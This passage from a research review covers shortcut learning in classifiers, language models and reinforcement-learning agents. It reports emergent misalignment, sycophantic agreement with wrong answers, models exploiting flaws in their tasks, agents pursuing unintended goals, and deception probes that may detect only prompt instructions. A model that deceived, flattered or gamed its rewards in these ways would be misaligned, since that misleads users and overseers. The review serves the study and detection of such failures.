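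The added information is a person's judgement of whether each feature has anything to do with the profession. She can make this judgement from her knowledge of the task, without a biography of a male nurse. But this works only if each feature can be judged relevant or irrelevant. A feature that is active for "nursing as women's work" combines profession and gender, so switching it off would also remove part of the intended signal.

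Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, applies the same idea while a language model is training. Someone first identifies a direction v in the model's activations as the unwanted concept. During fine-tuning, the method removes that direction from the activations h:

$$h' = h - (v\cdot h)\,v$$

Here v has length 1. The model can then learn the task only through what remains.

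*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) reports results on *emergent misalignment*, in which a model that learns to write insecure code also begins to give harmful or malicious answers to unrelated questions. The paper treats this as shortcut learning. The people who created the training examples asked for code with hidden vulnerabilities, as if from a malicious programmer, so every example combines the coding task with a malicious persona.

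The aim of the experiment was to keep the narrow behaviour (writing insecure code) without the broad misalignment. The table includes the paper's own method, GRASP, for comparison. The first column shows the share of coherent answers to general questions that were misaligned, and the second shows how often the model wrote vulnerable code when it was meant to.

| Method | Who identifies the unwanted concept | Misaligned answers | Vulnerable code |
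|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | Nobody | 4.0% | 93.9% |
| Concept ablation, principal components | A person or labels | 0.5% | 84.8% |
| Concept ablation, sparse autoencoder | A person or labels | 2.4% | 87.3% |
| GRASP | Nobody, under assumptions | 0.0% | 92.3% |

Concept ablation reduced misalignment in both versions but also made the model somewhat worse at the task. The model wrote vulnerable code 39.9% of the time before any fine-tuning. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues argue that removing a concept completely is too aggressive, because the pretrained model may also use it for legitimate parts of the task.

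### Where methods without labels get their information

GRASP seems to contradict the argument that a complete correlation needs outside information, because nobody tells it which concept to remove. It works in three steps:

1. Fine-tune the model in the ordinary way, using a method (LoRA) that learns a small matrix of changes to the weights at each of many places in the model.
2. At each place, find the strongest single pattern in that matrix. It consists of a direction v that the model reads from and a direction u that it writes to.
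3. Discard the changes and fine-tune again from the original model, but remove this pattern from every gradient g:

$$g \leftarrow g - \langle g, uv^\top\rangle\, uv^\top$$

The model can still use whatever it already knew along that pattern, but fine-tuning can't strengthen it.

This removes the shortcut only if the shortcut is the strongest pattern, and Gilligan-Lee and colleagues make three assumptions that ensure it is. First, the shortcut has to push the weights in the same direction in every example. Second, the task has to be varied, so that its effects are spread over many directions. Insecure code, for example, includes many kinds of vulnerability. Third, the shortcut has to push the weights much harder than the task does, an assumption they call "spurious means surprising". Before fine-tuning, the model treats the task and the shortcut as unrelated, so it assigns a low probability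 to the two always occurring together, which produces large gradients.

They prove that the overlap between the pattern found and the true shortcut, where 1 is a perfect match, is at least

$$1 - \frac{2\lVert\mu_T\rVert}{\bar\alpha_S\sqrt{r_T}}$$

minus a term that shrinks as the data set grows. Here ‖μ_T‖ is the size of the task's average push, ᾱ_S is the size of the shortcut's, and r_T is the number of directions over which the task is spread. If the shortcut's push is five times as large as the task's and the task has 16 directions, the overlap is at least 0.9. If the two pushes are equal and the task has only four directions, the bound is zero and guarantees nothing.

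The missing information therefore comes from the pretrained model, whose training data included plenty of code without malice, and from the assumption that the surprising feature is the unintended one. The fine-tuning data alone does not support that assumption. If a company used examples from many different tasks to teach a model an unusual house style, the style would be consistent and surprising, so GRASP would treat it as the shortcut.

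A shortcut can also fail the third assumption. Water behind a waterbird would not be surprising to a model trained on thousands of photographs of ducks on ponds, even though the background is a shortcut. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues consider it correct for the method not to identify a natural correlation like this, but a developer whose classifier fails on ducks in meadows still has a problem. The researchers also suggest that a user can inspect the pattern and decide whether it is worth removing, which again relies on a person's judgement.

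Gilligan-Lee and colleagues chose three data sets for which the assumptions are plausible, and the results on them are good. None of the 800 answers from the model trained on insecure code was misaligned, which by the rule of three puts the true rate below about 0.4%. On the bad medical advice data set, misaligned answers fell from 2.7% to 0.5%.

The third data set consisted of financial advice from Reddit. About politics, 70% of the documents leaned right and the other 30% were neutral, so the correlation between financial advice and right-leaning politics was not complete. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the probability of a right-leaning answer on unrelated political topics from 33.6% to 47.3%, while with GRASP it rose only to 39.7%. Fine-tuning also lowered the quality of the financial advice from 1.69 to 0.77 on a five-point scale, and GRASP recovered only part of that loss, reaching 0.99.

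*Consistency training* also uses no human labels, but its information comes from a different source. It teaches a model to give similar answers to related inputs, or to imitate its own highest-scoring answers. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested seven such methods on 108 models they had deliberately trained to misbehave.

One kind of misbehaviour came from a complete correlation. In the training data, users proposed answers to greatest common divisor problems and asked whether they were right. The users' answers were always correct and the model always confirmed them, so "confirm correct answers" and "confirm whatever the user says" fit the data equally well. In testing, the users proposed wrong answers, and Africa and Mani measured how often the model still agreed.

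Consistency training reduced this sycophancy in only 25% of 174 runs. Other kinds of misbehaviour often decreased, including emergent misalignment, which fell in 72% of its runs. Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training reinforces behaviour that is stable across prompts and samples, and agreeing with the user is very stable. Simply training a model on its own most likely answers did not increase sycophancy on average.

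Two of the methods also received information about the shortcut. They use pairs of prompts, one with the user's proposed answer and one without, and train the model to respond to both the same way. Whoever writes the pairs specifies what the model should ignore. Sycophancy still rose by an average of 18.8 percentage points with one method and 10.0 with the other, though the second result was not statistically significant. The model had to imitate its own answers to the prompts without a proposed answer, and Africa and Mani explain that these answers were often already sycophantic. Earlier work found that such methods help models whose answers to those prompts are mostly sound.

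The effect also depends on what the model learned before consistency training. The training raised sycophancy by 19.8 points on average in the base Llama 3.1 models, which had been trained only to predict text, but the change was close to zero in the versions already trained to follow instructions.

The evidence that consistency training entrenches shortcuts is limited to sycophancy. Africa and Mani also trained models on restaurant reviews in which mentions of "ambiance" correlated with particular ratings. The methods reduced reliance on that shortcut in half of the runs.

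GRASP uses the model from before the confounded training as its reference, while consistency training uses the model that has already learned from the confounded data. One of Africa and Mani's tests suggests that this difference matters. They took a model trained to exploit flaws in its tasks and replaced some of its own labels with answers from the original instruction-tuned model, which reduced the misbehaviour further. Answers from a larger, more capable model made the result worse, so the improvement did not come from simply using a better source of labels.

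## Classifiers for medicine, language and monitoring, sorted by their training data

Researchers have documented many shortcuts in real data, but they seldom report how many counterexamples the training set contained. In the cases below, they range from none to perhaps a third of the positive examples. Almost all the evidence comes from models that researchers trained to study, so the cases show how training data can lead a model to learn a shortcut, but not how much harm resulted.

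### Chest drains and collapsed lungs

In a pneumothorax, air collects between the lung and the chest wall, and the lung collapses. Doctors commonly treat it by inserting a tube called a chest drain, which is easy to see on an X-ray. A classifier for pneumothorax can therefore score well by detecting the drain, but it will then miss untreated patients, who are the ones in danger.

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examines a research model built on ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. A radiologist reviewed the model's mistakes and noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it had missed had no chest drain. Oakden-Rayner then checked every pneumothorax image in the test set and found that about 80% showed a drain.

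The table gives each model's AUC, the probability that it scores a random X-ray with a pneumothorax higher than a random X-ray without one. Guessing gives 0.5. The last two rows come from *Diversify and Disambiguate*, which repeated the test with its own models.

| Model | All pneumothoraces | With a drain | Without a drain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oakden-Rayner and colleagues | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.77 |
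| Standard training | 0.828 | 0.904 | 0.717 |
| DivDis | 0.836 | 0.902 | 0.737 |

If every column uses the same X-rays without pneumothorax, the first figure in each row should be the average of the other two, weighted by the share of pneumothorax cases with drains. If that share were 80%, the first figure in the first row would be 0.91 instead of 0.87. A share of about 60% fits all three rows. So probably 20% to 40% of the pneumothoraces in the test set had no drain.

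X-rays that show a pneumothorax but no drain are counterexamples. Oakden-Rayner labelled drains only in the test set, but the training set presumably has these counterexamples at a similar rate. The second kind of counterexample is an X-ray that shows a drain but no pneumothorax. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) notes that ChestX-ray14 has no drain labels for X-rays without pneumothorax, so nobody has counted the second kind.

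A lower AUC on one group does not prove that a model uses a shortcut. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tested a classifier that detected 98.1% of hip fractures overall but only 90.0% of the 38 subtle ones, probably because subtle fractures are hard to see. Pneumothoraces that doctors leave undrained may also be smaller and harder to see. When their pneumothorax model reported a pneumothorax, it was right 90% of the time for cases with drains and 60% for cases without. If both calculations used the same false alarms, this figure would fall from 90% to about 69% even for a model that detected both kinds equally well, because there are fewer cases without drains.

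A comparison of men and women gives better evidence. Earlier work had found that pneumothorax classifiers perform differently for the two sexes, and *Slicing Through Bias* found that the share of patients with drains also differs by sex. On CheXpert, another collection of chest X-rays, the performance gap between the sexes was significant with the natural distribution of drains (p < 0.001) but not after balancing it (p > 0.1). Some gap may remain after balancing, but the result suggests that drains cause much of the original gap. A developer who audited only by sex would have found the gap and might have corrected for the wrong feature. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) argues more generally that audits by recorded attributes miss failures caused by unrecorded properties.

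Because some pneumothorax images show no drain, a search can find these counterexamples without drain labels. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues grouped the pneumothorax images in the test set by the model's internal features and compared a group with many errors to one with few. In the high-error group, 83% of images had no drain, compared with 16% in the low-error group and 20% overall. The same procedure failed on a set of bone and joint X-rays, where the groups hardly differed in the findings the researchers were looking for.

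Correcting the model was harder. DivDis, which chooses between two candidate rules, used unlabelled X-rays, half of which showed drains. It narrowed the gap between drained and undrained pneumothoraces only from 0.187 to 0.165. Some of that gap may remain because undrained pneumothoraces are hard to see, which no correction for drains would change.

Some labels in ChestX-ray14 are also doubtful, because its creators took them from radiology reports without checking each image. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that some X-rays taken after treatment are labelled positive for pneumothorax. If the lung has already re-expanded, only the drain still matches the label, so the image is a shortcut-labelled example. To avoid relying on such labels, the paper repeats its main test on a collection in which a radiologist outlined every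 pneumothorax.

### Word overlap in language inference

In language inference, the task in MultiNLI, a model judges whether one sentence, the premise, implies another, the hypothesis. "The nurse was helped by the pilot" implies "The pilot helped the nurse" but not "The nurse helped the pilot", although the premise contains every important word of both. A model that checks only for word overlap will accept both hypotheses.

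*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) counts how often this kind of rule succeeds and fails in the 392,702 sentence pairs of the MultiNLI training set. Its counts for broader rules include those for narrower ones, so the table lists the broader counts with the narrower ones subtracted.

| The hypothesis consists of | Pairs that fit the rule | Pairs that contradict it | Share that contradict it |
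|---|---|---|---|
| Words from the premise, but not one continuous stretch | 884 | 189 | 17.6% |
| A continuous stretch, but not a complete phrase or clause | 270 | 14 | 4.9% |
| A complete phrase or clause | 1,004 | 58 | 5.5% |
| All three | 2,158 | 261 | 10.8% |

The 261 counterexamples are 0.07% of the training set. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as when "I don't care" is paired with "I care". A model can fit those with a second shortcut, predicting a contradiction whenever it sees that pattern. This leaves 128 pairs that clearly count against the word-overlap shortcut.

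McCoy and colleagues trained four models, including BERT, on MultiNLI and tested them on HANS, a set of 30,000 pairs generated from templates so that the overlap rules fail on half. All four models were almost always right when the rules gave the right answer. When the rules gave the wrong answer, the models were right less than 10% of the time in most cases, although guessing would give 50%. BERT scored 0% on pairs that swap subject and object, even though other tests had shown that it can tell the two apart. McCoy and colleagues conclude that the training set did not make clear how to use this knowledge for inference.

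BERT did worst on hypotheses that are a continuous stretch of the premise but not a complete phrase, the type with only 14 counterexamples. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the test sentences of this type may be harder, or that BERT learned a general rule with exceptions. The small number of counterexamples is another possible reason, but three types are too few to tell.

The correlation between word overlap and label in MultiNLI is imperfect, but a developer who relies on a first model's mistakes to find counterexamples should treat it as complete. In one study, people agreed with the MultiNLI labels 92% of the time, so disputed labels are more than a hundred times as common as the 261 counterexamples to word overlap. Even if an error set as large as JTT's, about 30% of the training examples, included all 261, they would make up only about 0.2% of it. But a developer who already suspects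 word overlap doesn't need an error set, because a short program can find every relevant pair.

McCoy and colleagues then added 30,000 new pairs built from the same templates to the training set, increasing its size by about 8%. Half of these pairs contradict the overlap rules, so the number of counterexamples rose from 261 to about 15,000. The retrained models did very well on HANS, but the one that ignores word order still failed on pairs where the order matters. Accuracy on ordinary MultiNLI pairs hardly changed for BERT (84.1% to 84.4%) but fell from 72.4% to 66.0% for the model that ignores word order.

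The added pairs can introduce a new shortcut. In one experiment, McCoy and colleagues left out pairs in which a passive premise implies the hypothesis, but kept many in which it does not. BERT then scored 0% on the missing type. It had probably learned that a passive premise never implies the hypothesis, which was true of the added pairs. Anyone who adds counterexamples should therefore make a group table for the additions too.

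### COVID-19 X-rays from two sources

In 2020, several research groups reported classifiers that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, point out that these groups had taken images of patients with the disease from one source and images of patients without it from another. DeGrave and colleagues reproduced this design in data set I, then built data set II from two Spanish sources in the same region. The table shows the size of each source before they excluded unsuitable images.

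| Data set | Source | With COVID-19 | Without COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | GitHub-COVID (figures from papers and websites) | 408 | 0 |
| I | ChestX-ray14 (one US hospital) | 0 | 112,120 |
| II | BIMCV-COVID-19+ (several hospitals) | 1,596 | 0 |
| II | PadChest (one hospital) | 0 | 96,270 |

ChestX-ray14 dates from 2017, so it cannot contain a COVID-19 case, and its cell for COVID-19 cases is a structural zero. Any consistent difference between the two data sources is completely correlated with the diagnosis.

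The networks trained on data set I did well on new images from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on data set II. Those trained on data set II had a similar drop on data set I. To check other explanations, DeGrave and colleagues tried simpler models, which did no better. They also checked whether the diagnosis meant something different in the two data sets, since a patient can test positive without visible signs in the lungs. The gap remained when they counted only patients in whom a radiologist had noted such signs.

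They also tested shortcuts by editing images. X-rays carry a letter that marks the patient's left or right side, and its style differed between the sources. When they swapped the letters between an image with COVID-19 and one from a healthy patient, the network's odds of COVID-19 fell by a factor of about 280 for the first image and rose by a factor of about a million for the second. Swapping random patches of the same size had a significantly smaller effect. Moving the shoulders to the top corners of a healthy patient's image, where they tended to be in the COVID-19 images, raised the odds by a factor of about 700.

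Shortcuts also partly explain performance on the other data set. Networks can recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals, so a classifier that uses these can do well at a second hospital if they are linked to COVID-19 at both. A good result there is therefore not enough to rule out a shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their models' performance came from signs of the disease.

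Some methods train a network to make images from different sources indistinguishable. That can't work here, because removing information about the source also removes information about the diagnosis. DeGrave and colleagues recommend collecting and processing images in a way that matches the patients on whom the system will be used. In practice, this means including patients without COVID-19 from the same hospitals and period as those with it.

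*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes a way to check a collection for one suspected shortcut at a time. The researchers trained networks to detect only one property, such as sharpness or contrast, and then tested whether those networks could separate the images with COVID-19 from the rest. The networks could do this in COVIDx, an early open collection, but not in three collections that medical professionals had assembled. One of the three was BIMCV, the source of DeGrave and colleagues' positive cases. The two results are compatible, because DeGrave and colleagues took their negative cases from elsewhere, and a test for sharpness and contrast can't detect differences in lettering or posture.

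According to *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, a review a year after the pandemic began found a lack of clinically viable models, partly because of shortcuts.

### Coloured patches next to benign skin lesions

Some photographs in the ISIC collections, which researchers use to train skin cancer classifiers, show a coloured patch. *Dermoscopic Dark Corner Artifacts Removal* (2023) describes an experiment by Nauta and colleagues, who split the data so that patches appeared only in benign images. Their network based its benign predictions partly on the patches. It misdiagnosed significantly more malignant lesions when they inserted patches into the images.

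The correlation between patches and benign lesions is complete in one direction only. Some benign images have no patch, which contradicts the rule "no patch means malignant", but no malignant image has a patch, so nothing in the training set contradicts the rule "a patch means benign". As in a version of Waterbirds with only one minority group, a classifier can still fit every label with a mixed rule that predicts benign when there is a patch and relies on the lesion otherwise.

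A developer can fill the cell for malignant lesions with patches without asking a doctor for new diagnoses. Adding a patch to a photograph doesn't change the lesion, so the label remains correct. Nauta and colleagues used such images to test their network, but a developer could train on them too. She could also remove the patches from benign images, as Nauta and colleagues did automatically for their tests. In both cases she should check the result on real photographs, because a network might recognise traces of the editing.

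### Labels that depend on earlier decisions

In the 1990s, researchers trained models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home (Caruana et al., 2015). One model learned to predict a lower risk for patients with asthma. These patients did die less often, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the treatment was effective. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home could have denied them that treatment.

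The intended feature here is the danger a patient faces without special care, but the label records whether the patient died after whatever care the hospital gave. Suppose 20% of asthma patients would die with ordinary care, 5% die in intensive care, and 11% of other patients die. The recorded death rate for asthma patients would be an accurate 5%, and more records would only make that figure more precise. The asthma patients who survived are shortcut-labelled examples. Counterexamples would be asthma patients who died after ordinary care, but these were rare because hospitals treated asthma as an emergency.

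The researchers rejected their most accurate model, a neural network with an AUC of 0.86, because they could not tell what similar patterns it had learned. They preferred logistic regression, which had an AUC of 0.77 but used rules they could read. Caruana and colleagues later proposed a model that adds up a separate, readable contribution from each patient characteristic. A doctor can correct the contribution for asthma using their knowledge of how hospitals treat patients who have it.

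Labels can also depend on what doctors considered worth recording. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined a set of bone and joint X-rays with existing labels of "normal" or "abnormal". A radiologist who checked the images found that 92% of those with fractures were labeled "abnormal", but only 60% of those with degenerative joint disease. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues suspect that radiologists often leave out findings that don't matter for treatment. If so, the other 40% were labeled "normal" because the disease was clinically unimportant, and a model that learned this rule would match the recorded labels better than one that reported every abnormality.

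### The tank detector

A popular story about shortcuts has no documented system behind it. An army trains a neural network to find tanks in photographs, and the network works perfectly, but then someone notices that all the tank photographs were taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days. In other versions, the difference is the time of day or the type of film. The writer Gwern Branwen collected many versions and found no paper, data set or named project that matched them.

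The best evidence about the story's origin is a recollection by the computer scientist Edward Fredkin. He remembered attending a talk around 1960 about a system that could tell a picture with tanks from one without. He said he had pointed out that one picture looked sunny and the other cloudy, and suggested that the system might only be detecting brightness. If he remembered correctly, the story began as his objection, and nobody showed that the system had failed.

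The story describes a complete correlation accurately, but it is not evidence of how often one occurs. The COVID-19 classifiers are a better example, because DeGrave and colleagues published the counts and tested the shortcut. Steinmann and colleagues list other examples, including a model for sheet-metal manufacturing that predicted product quality from production speed instead of from the forces applied to the metal.

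### Training data that nobody can annotate

Counting counterexamples requires access to the training set and a way to record which examples contain the shortcut. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, argue that this is impractical for large vision-language models, which answer questions about images and are trained on huge collections from the web. They instead collected 11,225 questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly, then used GPT-4o and human reviewers to find the errors that a shortcut might explain. For each of these, they generated images with and without the suspected shortcut. They kept 124 cases in which at least one of three models was at least 30 percentage points less accurate when the shortcut was present.

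A model relies on a shortcut if, for example, it assumes it is raining because someone is holding an umbrella, although the sun is visible. Yang and colleagues tested 15 models, all released in 2025 or earlier, on 124 original questions. All of them did worse than guessing. The best model answered 37.9% correctly, while guessing would get 40.7%. The scores are low partly because Yang and colleagues had chosen questions that a strong model got wrong. The generated images with the shortcut are a fairer test, and on these the best model answered 51.5% correctly, compared with 82.0% on ordinary questions.

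Yang and colleagues then trained one of the models on generated images for some of the shortcuts and tested it on others. Its accuracy rose from 35.2% to 78.4%, so it had learned something more general than a correction for each shortcut. But it also lost about 14 points on ordinary questions. Without the counts from its original training data, nobody can say whether it learned the shortcuts from complete correlations or from common patterns with exceptions. When developers can't inspect the training data, the main way to find out what a model relies on is to test it on conflicting examples.

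### Probes for deception and sycophancy

Some researchers monitor a language model with a probe on its activations. To train a probe for deception, they need examples of deceptive and honest behaviour. Natural examples are rare and hard to label, so researchers usually construct them, which can introduce a shortcut. If they get every deceptive example by telling the model to lie, the instruction is completely correlated with deception.

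In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) measured how well a probe can perform when none of its training images contain the intended concept. For each of 148 concepts, such as "horse" and "car", they trained an ordinary probe on a ResNet-50 using 50 images with the object and 50 without. They then found images that this probe wrongly classified as containing the object, such as a field without a horse. They trained a second probe to separate 50 of these from other images without the object.

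The second probe had never seen an example of the concept, but it detected the concept with 74% average accuracy, against 81% for the ordinary probe. Since guessing gives 50%, it achieved about three quarters of the ordinary probe's advantage over chance. The two probes also responded to similar directions in the network's activations, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62, where 1 means the same direction. Probes for two related objects, a sink and a toilet, had a similarity of 0.44. A probe with good accuracy may therefore mostly detect things that accompany its concept.

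The image results do not show how large the problem is for deception. But Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that every training set could be separated perfectly, because a probe has far more parameters than there are training examples. Language-model probes often have the same imbalance, so many directions can fit the constructed examples equally well. Lie detection is especially vulnerable because lying was one of the weakest features in the 2026 experiment with pairs of text features.

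There is also evidence that training on constructed examples can work. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained probes to detect deception by the language model Llama 3.3 70B. They trained one version on pairs of conversations in which the prompt told the model to be either honest or deceptive. In more realistic tests, including one in which the model conceals insider trading, the probes separated honest from deceptive answers with an AUC between 0.96 and 0.999. They had therefore probably learned to detect more than an instruction to lie in the prompt. However, the researchers considered this performance insufficient for a robust defence against deception. The test scenarios were also designed by researchers.

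The construction is therefore a shortcut in some cases and not in others, and a probe's accuracy on examples made in the same way can't show which. A developer has one advantage over someone with hospital records, because she can construct the missing cells herself. For sycophancy, there are four combinations:

| | User's claim is true | User's claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| Model agrees | Not sycophantic | Sycophantic |
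| Model disagrees | Not sycophantic | Not sycophantic |

If she uses only false claims, agreement matches the label in every example, and the probe may flag the model whenever it agrees with a true claim. If she uses only examples in which the model agrees, the probe may learn to detect false claims. Including all four combinations of true or false claims and agreement or disagreement rules out both shortcuts. For deception, she would similarly need honest answers to prompts that tell the model to lie, and deceptive answers to prompts that don't. This works only for shortcuts she has thought of. Constructed conversations might also differ from real ones in length, tone or subject, so she should test the probe on natural cases that people have checked, even if there are only a few.

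The table lists each case with the number of counterexamples in its training data, as far as anyone has reported or can calculate it.

| Case | Shortcut | Counterexamples in training | Regime | Remedy tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax in X-rays | Chest drain | Not counted; 20–40% of positive cases in the test set | Imperfect correlation | DivDis, with a small gain |
| Language inference | Word overlap | 261 of 392,702 pairs, or 128 without the negation pattern | Imperfect, but too sparse for error-based methods | 30,000 added pairs, which worked on the types they included |
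| COVID-19 in X-rays | Anything that differs between the sources | 0 | Complete correlation | Sources from one region, which failed |
| Skin cancer | Coloured patch | 0 malignant lesions with a patch | Complete in one direction | Inserting and removing patches, for testing only |
| Pneumonia risk | Asthma, through intensive care | Probably few | Labels follow the shortcut | A readable model that doctors can correct |
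| Tank detector | Weather | No known data set | Legend | None |
| Vision-language models | 124 kinds, such as an umbrella for rain | Unknown | Unknown | Training on generated images, which cost accuracy on ordinary questions |
| Image probes | Things that accompany the concept | Not counted | Many directions fit the examples | Probes that take account of where the concept appears, which helped |
| Deception probes | Instruction to deceive | 0 if every deceptive example has the instruction | Complete by construction | Tests in more realistic scenarios, with good results |

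## Agents that learned the wrong goal, sorted by their training environments

An agent takes a series of actions, such as moves through a maze, whereas a classifier gives one answer per input. In reinforcement learning, the environment returns a number called the reward when the agent does what the developer wants, and training makes the actions that led to high reward more likely. A shortcut here is an unintended goal that earned about as much reward in training as the intended one. An agent that has learned the unintended goal can still act competently in a new environment while pursuing the wrong goal, which researchers call goal misgeneralization.

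### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard example. It uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for getting the coin. In the 100,000 training levels, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it to random places for testing, the agent still dodged the enemies and reached the end of the level, but it generally ignored the coin.

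An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it often. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper on the same game, found that an agent trained in this way got the coin in 59.1% of test levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.5%. The paper suggests that the trained agent did slightly better because it was good at avoiding monsters and lava. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and made the coin invisible. The agent's reward hardly changed, which also suggests that it ignored the coin.

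The correlation in these training levels is complete, so "get the coin", "run to the right" and "touch the end wall" all earn the same reward. Langosco and colleagues found that two parts of one agent had learned different rules. The critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come, gave its highest values near the end wall, whether or not a coin was visible. The actor, which chooses the moves, had learned to go right. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there.

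They then placed the coin at random in a small share of the training levels. Randomizing only 2% of levels made the agent pursue the coin far more reliably in testing, and larger shares helped further. They did not try shares between 0 and 2%. Shah and colleagues got a similar result by placing the coin anywhere in the last 20% of each level, after which their agent found coins anywhere in a level.

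Both groups distinguish these failures from plain incompetence. Langosco and colleagues speak of goal misgeneralization if the test reward is low and the agent's path τ is more probable under a mixture of goal-seeking agents than under a mixture of "devices", which are fixed rules for reacting to what is nearby:

$$\sum_{R} p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R) \;>\; \sum_{d} p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

Here R runs over possible goals, d over possible devices, and η gives each one's prior probability. In a small grid world, this test gave a policy that walked to the goal's old location a 99.99% probability of being an agent. It gave 7% to a policy that had memorised one route and otherwise moved at random. The calculation quickly becomes impossible in larger environments.

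Shah and colleagues use a looser definition that also covers models trained without rewards. In the new setting, the model's behaviour must fit some other task even though it can still do the intended one, perhaps after a little tuning. "Goal" describes only behaviour, so the model need not represent it internally.

### Reaching a conflict and losing reward there

A label gives the right answer whatever the model predicts, but a reward only scores what the agent did. An environment can therefore contain counterexamples that teach the agent nothing, either because it never reaches them or because both goals earn nearly the same reward there. As a rough guide, following the shortcut goal costs an agent

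$$\text{reward lost per level} = \alpha \times v \times \Delta,$$

where α is the share of levels that contain a conflict, v is the chance that the agent runs into the conflict, and Δ is the reward it loses there.

For CoinRun with coins placed at random in 2% of levels, α is 0.02. Going by the 59.1% above, an agent that ignores the coin misses it in about 41% of those levels and loses 10 points each time. The average loss is about 0.08 points per level, or 0.8% of the maximum, and Langosco and colleagues' result suggests that this is enough for the agent to learn to pursue the coin. Reaching some coins by accident probably helped, since an agent that never touched a coin in the middle of a level could not have learned that such coins give reward.

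A developer who counts the levels with a conflict will overestimate how much her agent can learn from them. It is better to count the conflicts in the recorded episodes and check how much reward the agent lost in each.

The argument about two worlds with the same training set also applies to agents if the recorded episodes contain no conflicts. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls this situation goal-environment ambiguity and shows that training may produce an agent with the wrong goal.

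Unlike a set of labelled photographs, a simulated game has a reward function that already covers the missing cases. CoinRun would have given 10 points for a coin in the middle of a level, but no such level came up in training. The developer only has to generate those levels, without having anyone label them.

### Environments without any conflict

In one of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, the cheese was always in the upper right corner during training. When they placed it elsewhere, the agent still went to that corner.

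They then placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner and enlarged the region in steps. Performance on fully random mazes improved, but to their surprise the agent kept using location until the region was quite large. Counterexamples were common, since even with a region of nine squares, the cheese would be outside the corner in about eight mazes out of nine. The agent may have kept using location because Δ was small. An agent that heads for the corner ends up a few steps from the cheese and loses little by searching from there.

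In another maze, the training target was always a yellow diagonal line, so colour and shape were perfectly correlated. When the agent was then offered a yellow gem and a red line in testing, it chose the gem 89% of the time. The paper calls this goal misgeneralization only if the developer wanted the agent to seek lines. The training reward can't show whether the developer did, because it is consistent with either goal.

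Brown and Young (2026) studied the same ambiguity more systematically in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 108 agents to reach objects with a fixed colour and shape, such as a red cross, and then made them choose between pairs of other objects. Shape tended to matter more than colour in their mazes, the opposite of the result with the gem. So which feature an agent follows seems to depend on the particular colours and shapes, and perhaps on the network.

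The agents' choices were still fairly orderly. Brown and Young gave each object one score per agent, and these scores predicted the preferred object in 89.7% of held-out pairs. Similarly, for pairs of text features, one strength per feature predicted which feature a classifier would follow.

Ninety-six of the agents also trained in two stages, with a second target after the first. They still valued features of the first target even if the second target lacked them. If the two targets shared a feature, the agent valued that feature more and learned much less about the second target's new feature. For example, an agent trained on a red cross and then a red ring would mostly learn to value red. Reversing the order of the targets could change the result a lot. A developer who examines only the last stage of training may therefore miss why an agent prefers one goal.

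Shah and colleagues describe an agent that other researchers had trained to visit coloured spheres in a hidden order, with a reward for each correct sphere and a penalty for each wrong one. During training, the agent often had a bot partner programmed to visit the spheres in the right order. Following the bot and getting the order right were the same thing whenever the bot was present. When Shah and colleagues replaced the bot with one that always went to a wrong sphere, the agent followed it and did far worse than an agent acting at random.

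The agent could see the penalties in its past rewards. But in training, following the partner had never been a mistake, so the agent had no reason to learn to stop. The researchers who built the agent suggested training it with a wider range of partners.

### Conflicts that the agent seldom reaches

Shah and colleagues built a grid world with apples, shields and monsters that chase the agent. The agent gains one point for each apple and loses one for each collision with a monster. A shield destroys the next monster that hits the agent. The best strategy is to collect shields while monsters remain, then collect apples. The shortcut goal is to always prefer shields.

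One agent trained on 25-step episodes and was tested on 200-step episodes. Monsters are almost always present during the first 25 steps, but later in an episode a trained agent has often destroyed them all. The agent kept collecting shields at the expense of apples, though less than it would have if it always preferred shields. An agent trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like one trained on 200-step episodes.

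The game's rules were the same in both cases, and only the episode length kept the first agent from reaching the situation that separates the two goals. Shah and colleagues do not report how many 25-step episodes ended without monsters, so the counterexample rate is unknown. They do note that the agent had some relevant information, because it ate some apples and was never rewarded for a shield.

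In a second grid world, the agent earns a point for each tree it chops, and trees grow back faster when more are standing. With n trees out of a maximum of 10, the chance of a new tree at each step is

$$r = \max\!\left(10^{-6},\; 0.3\,\frac{\log(1+n)}{\log 11}\right).$$

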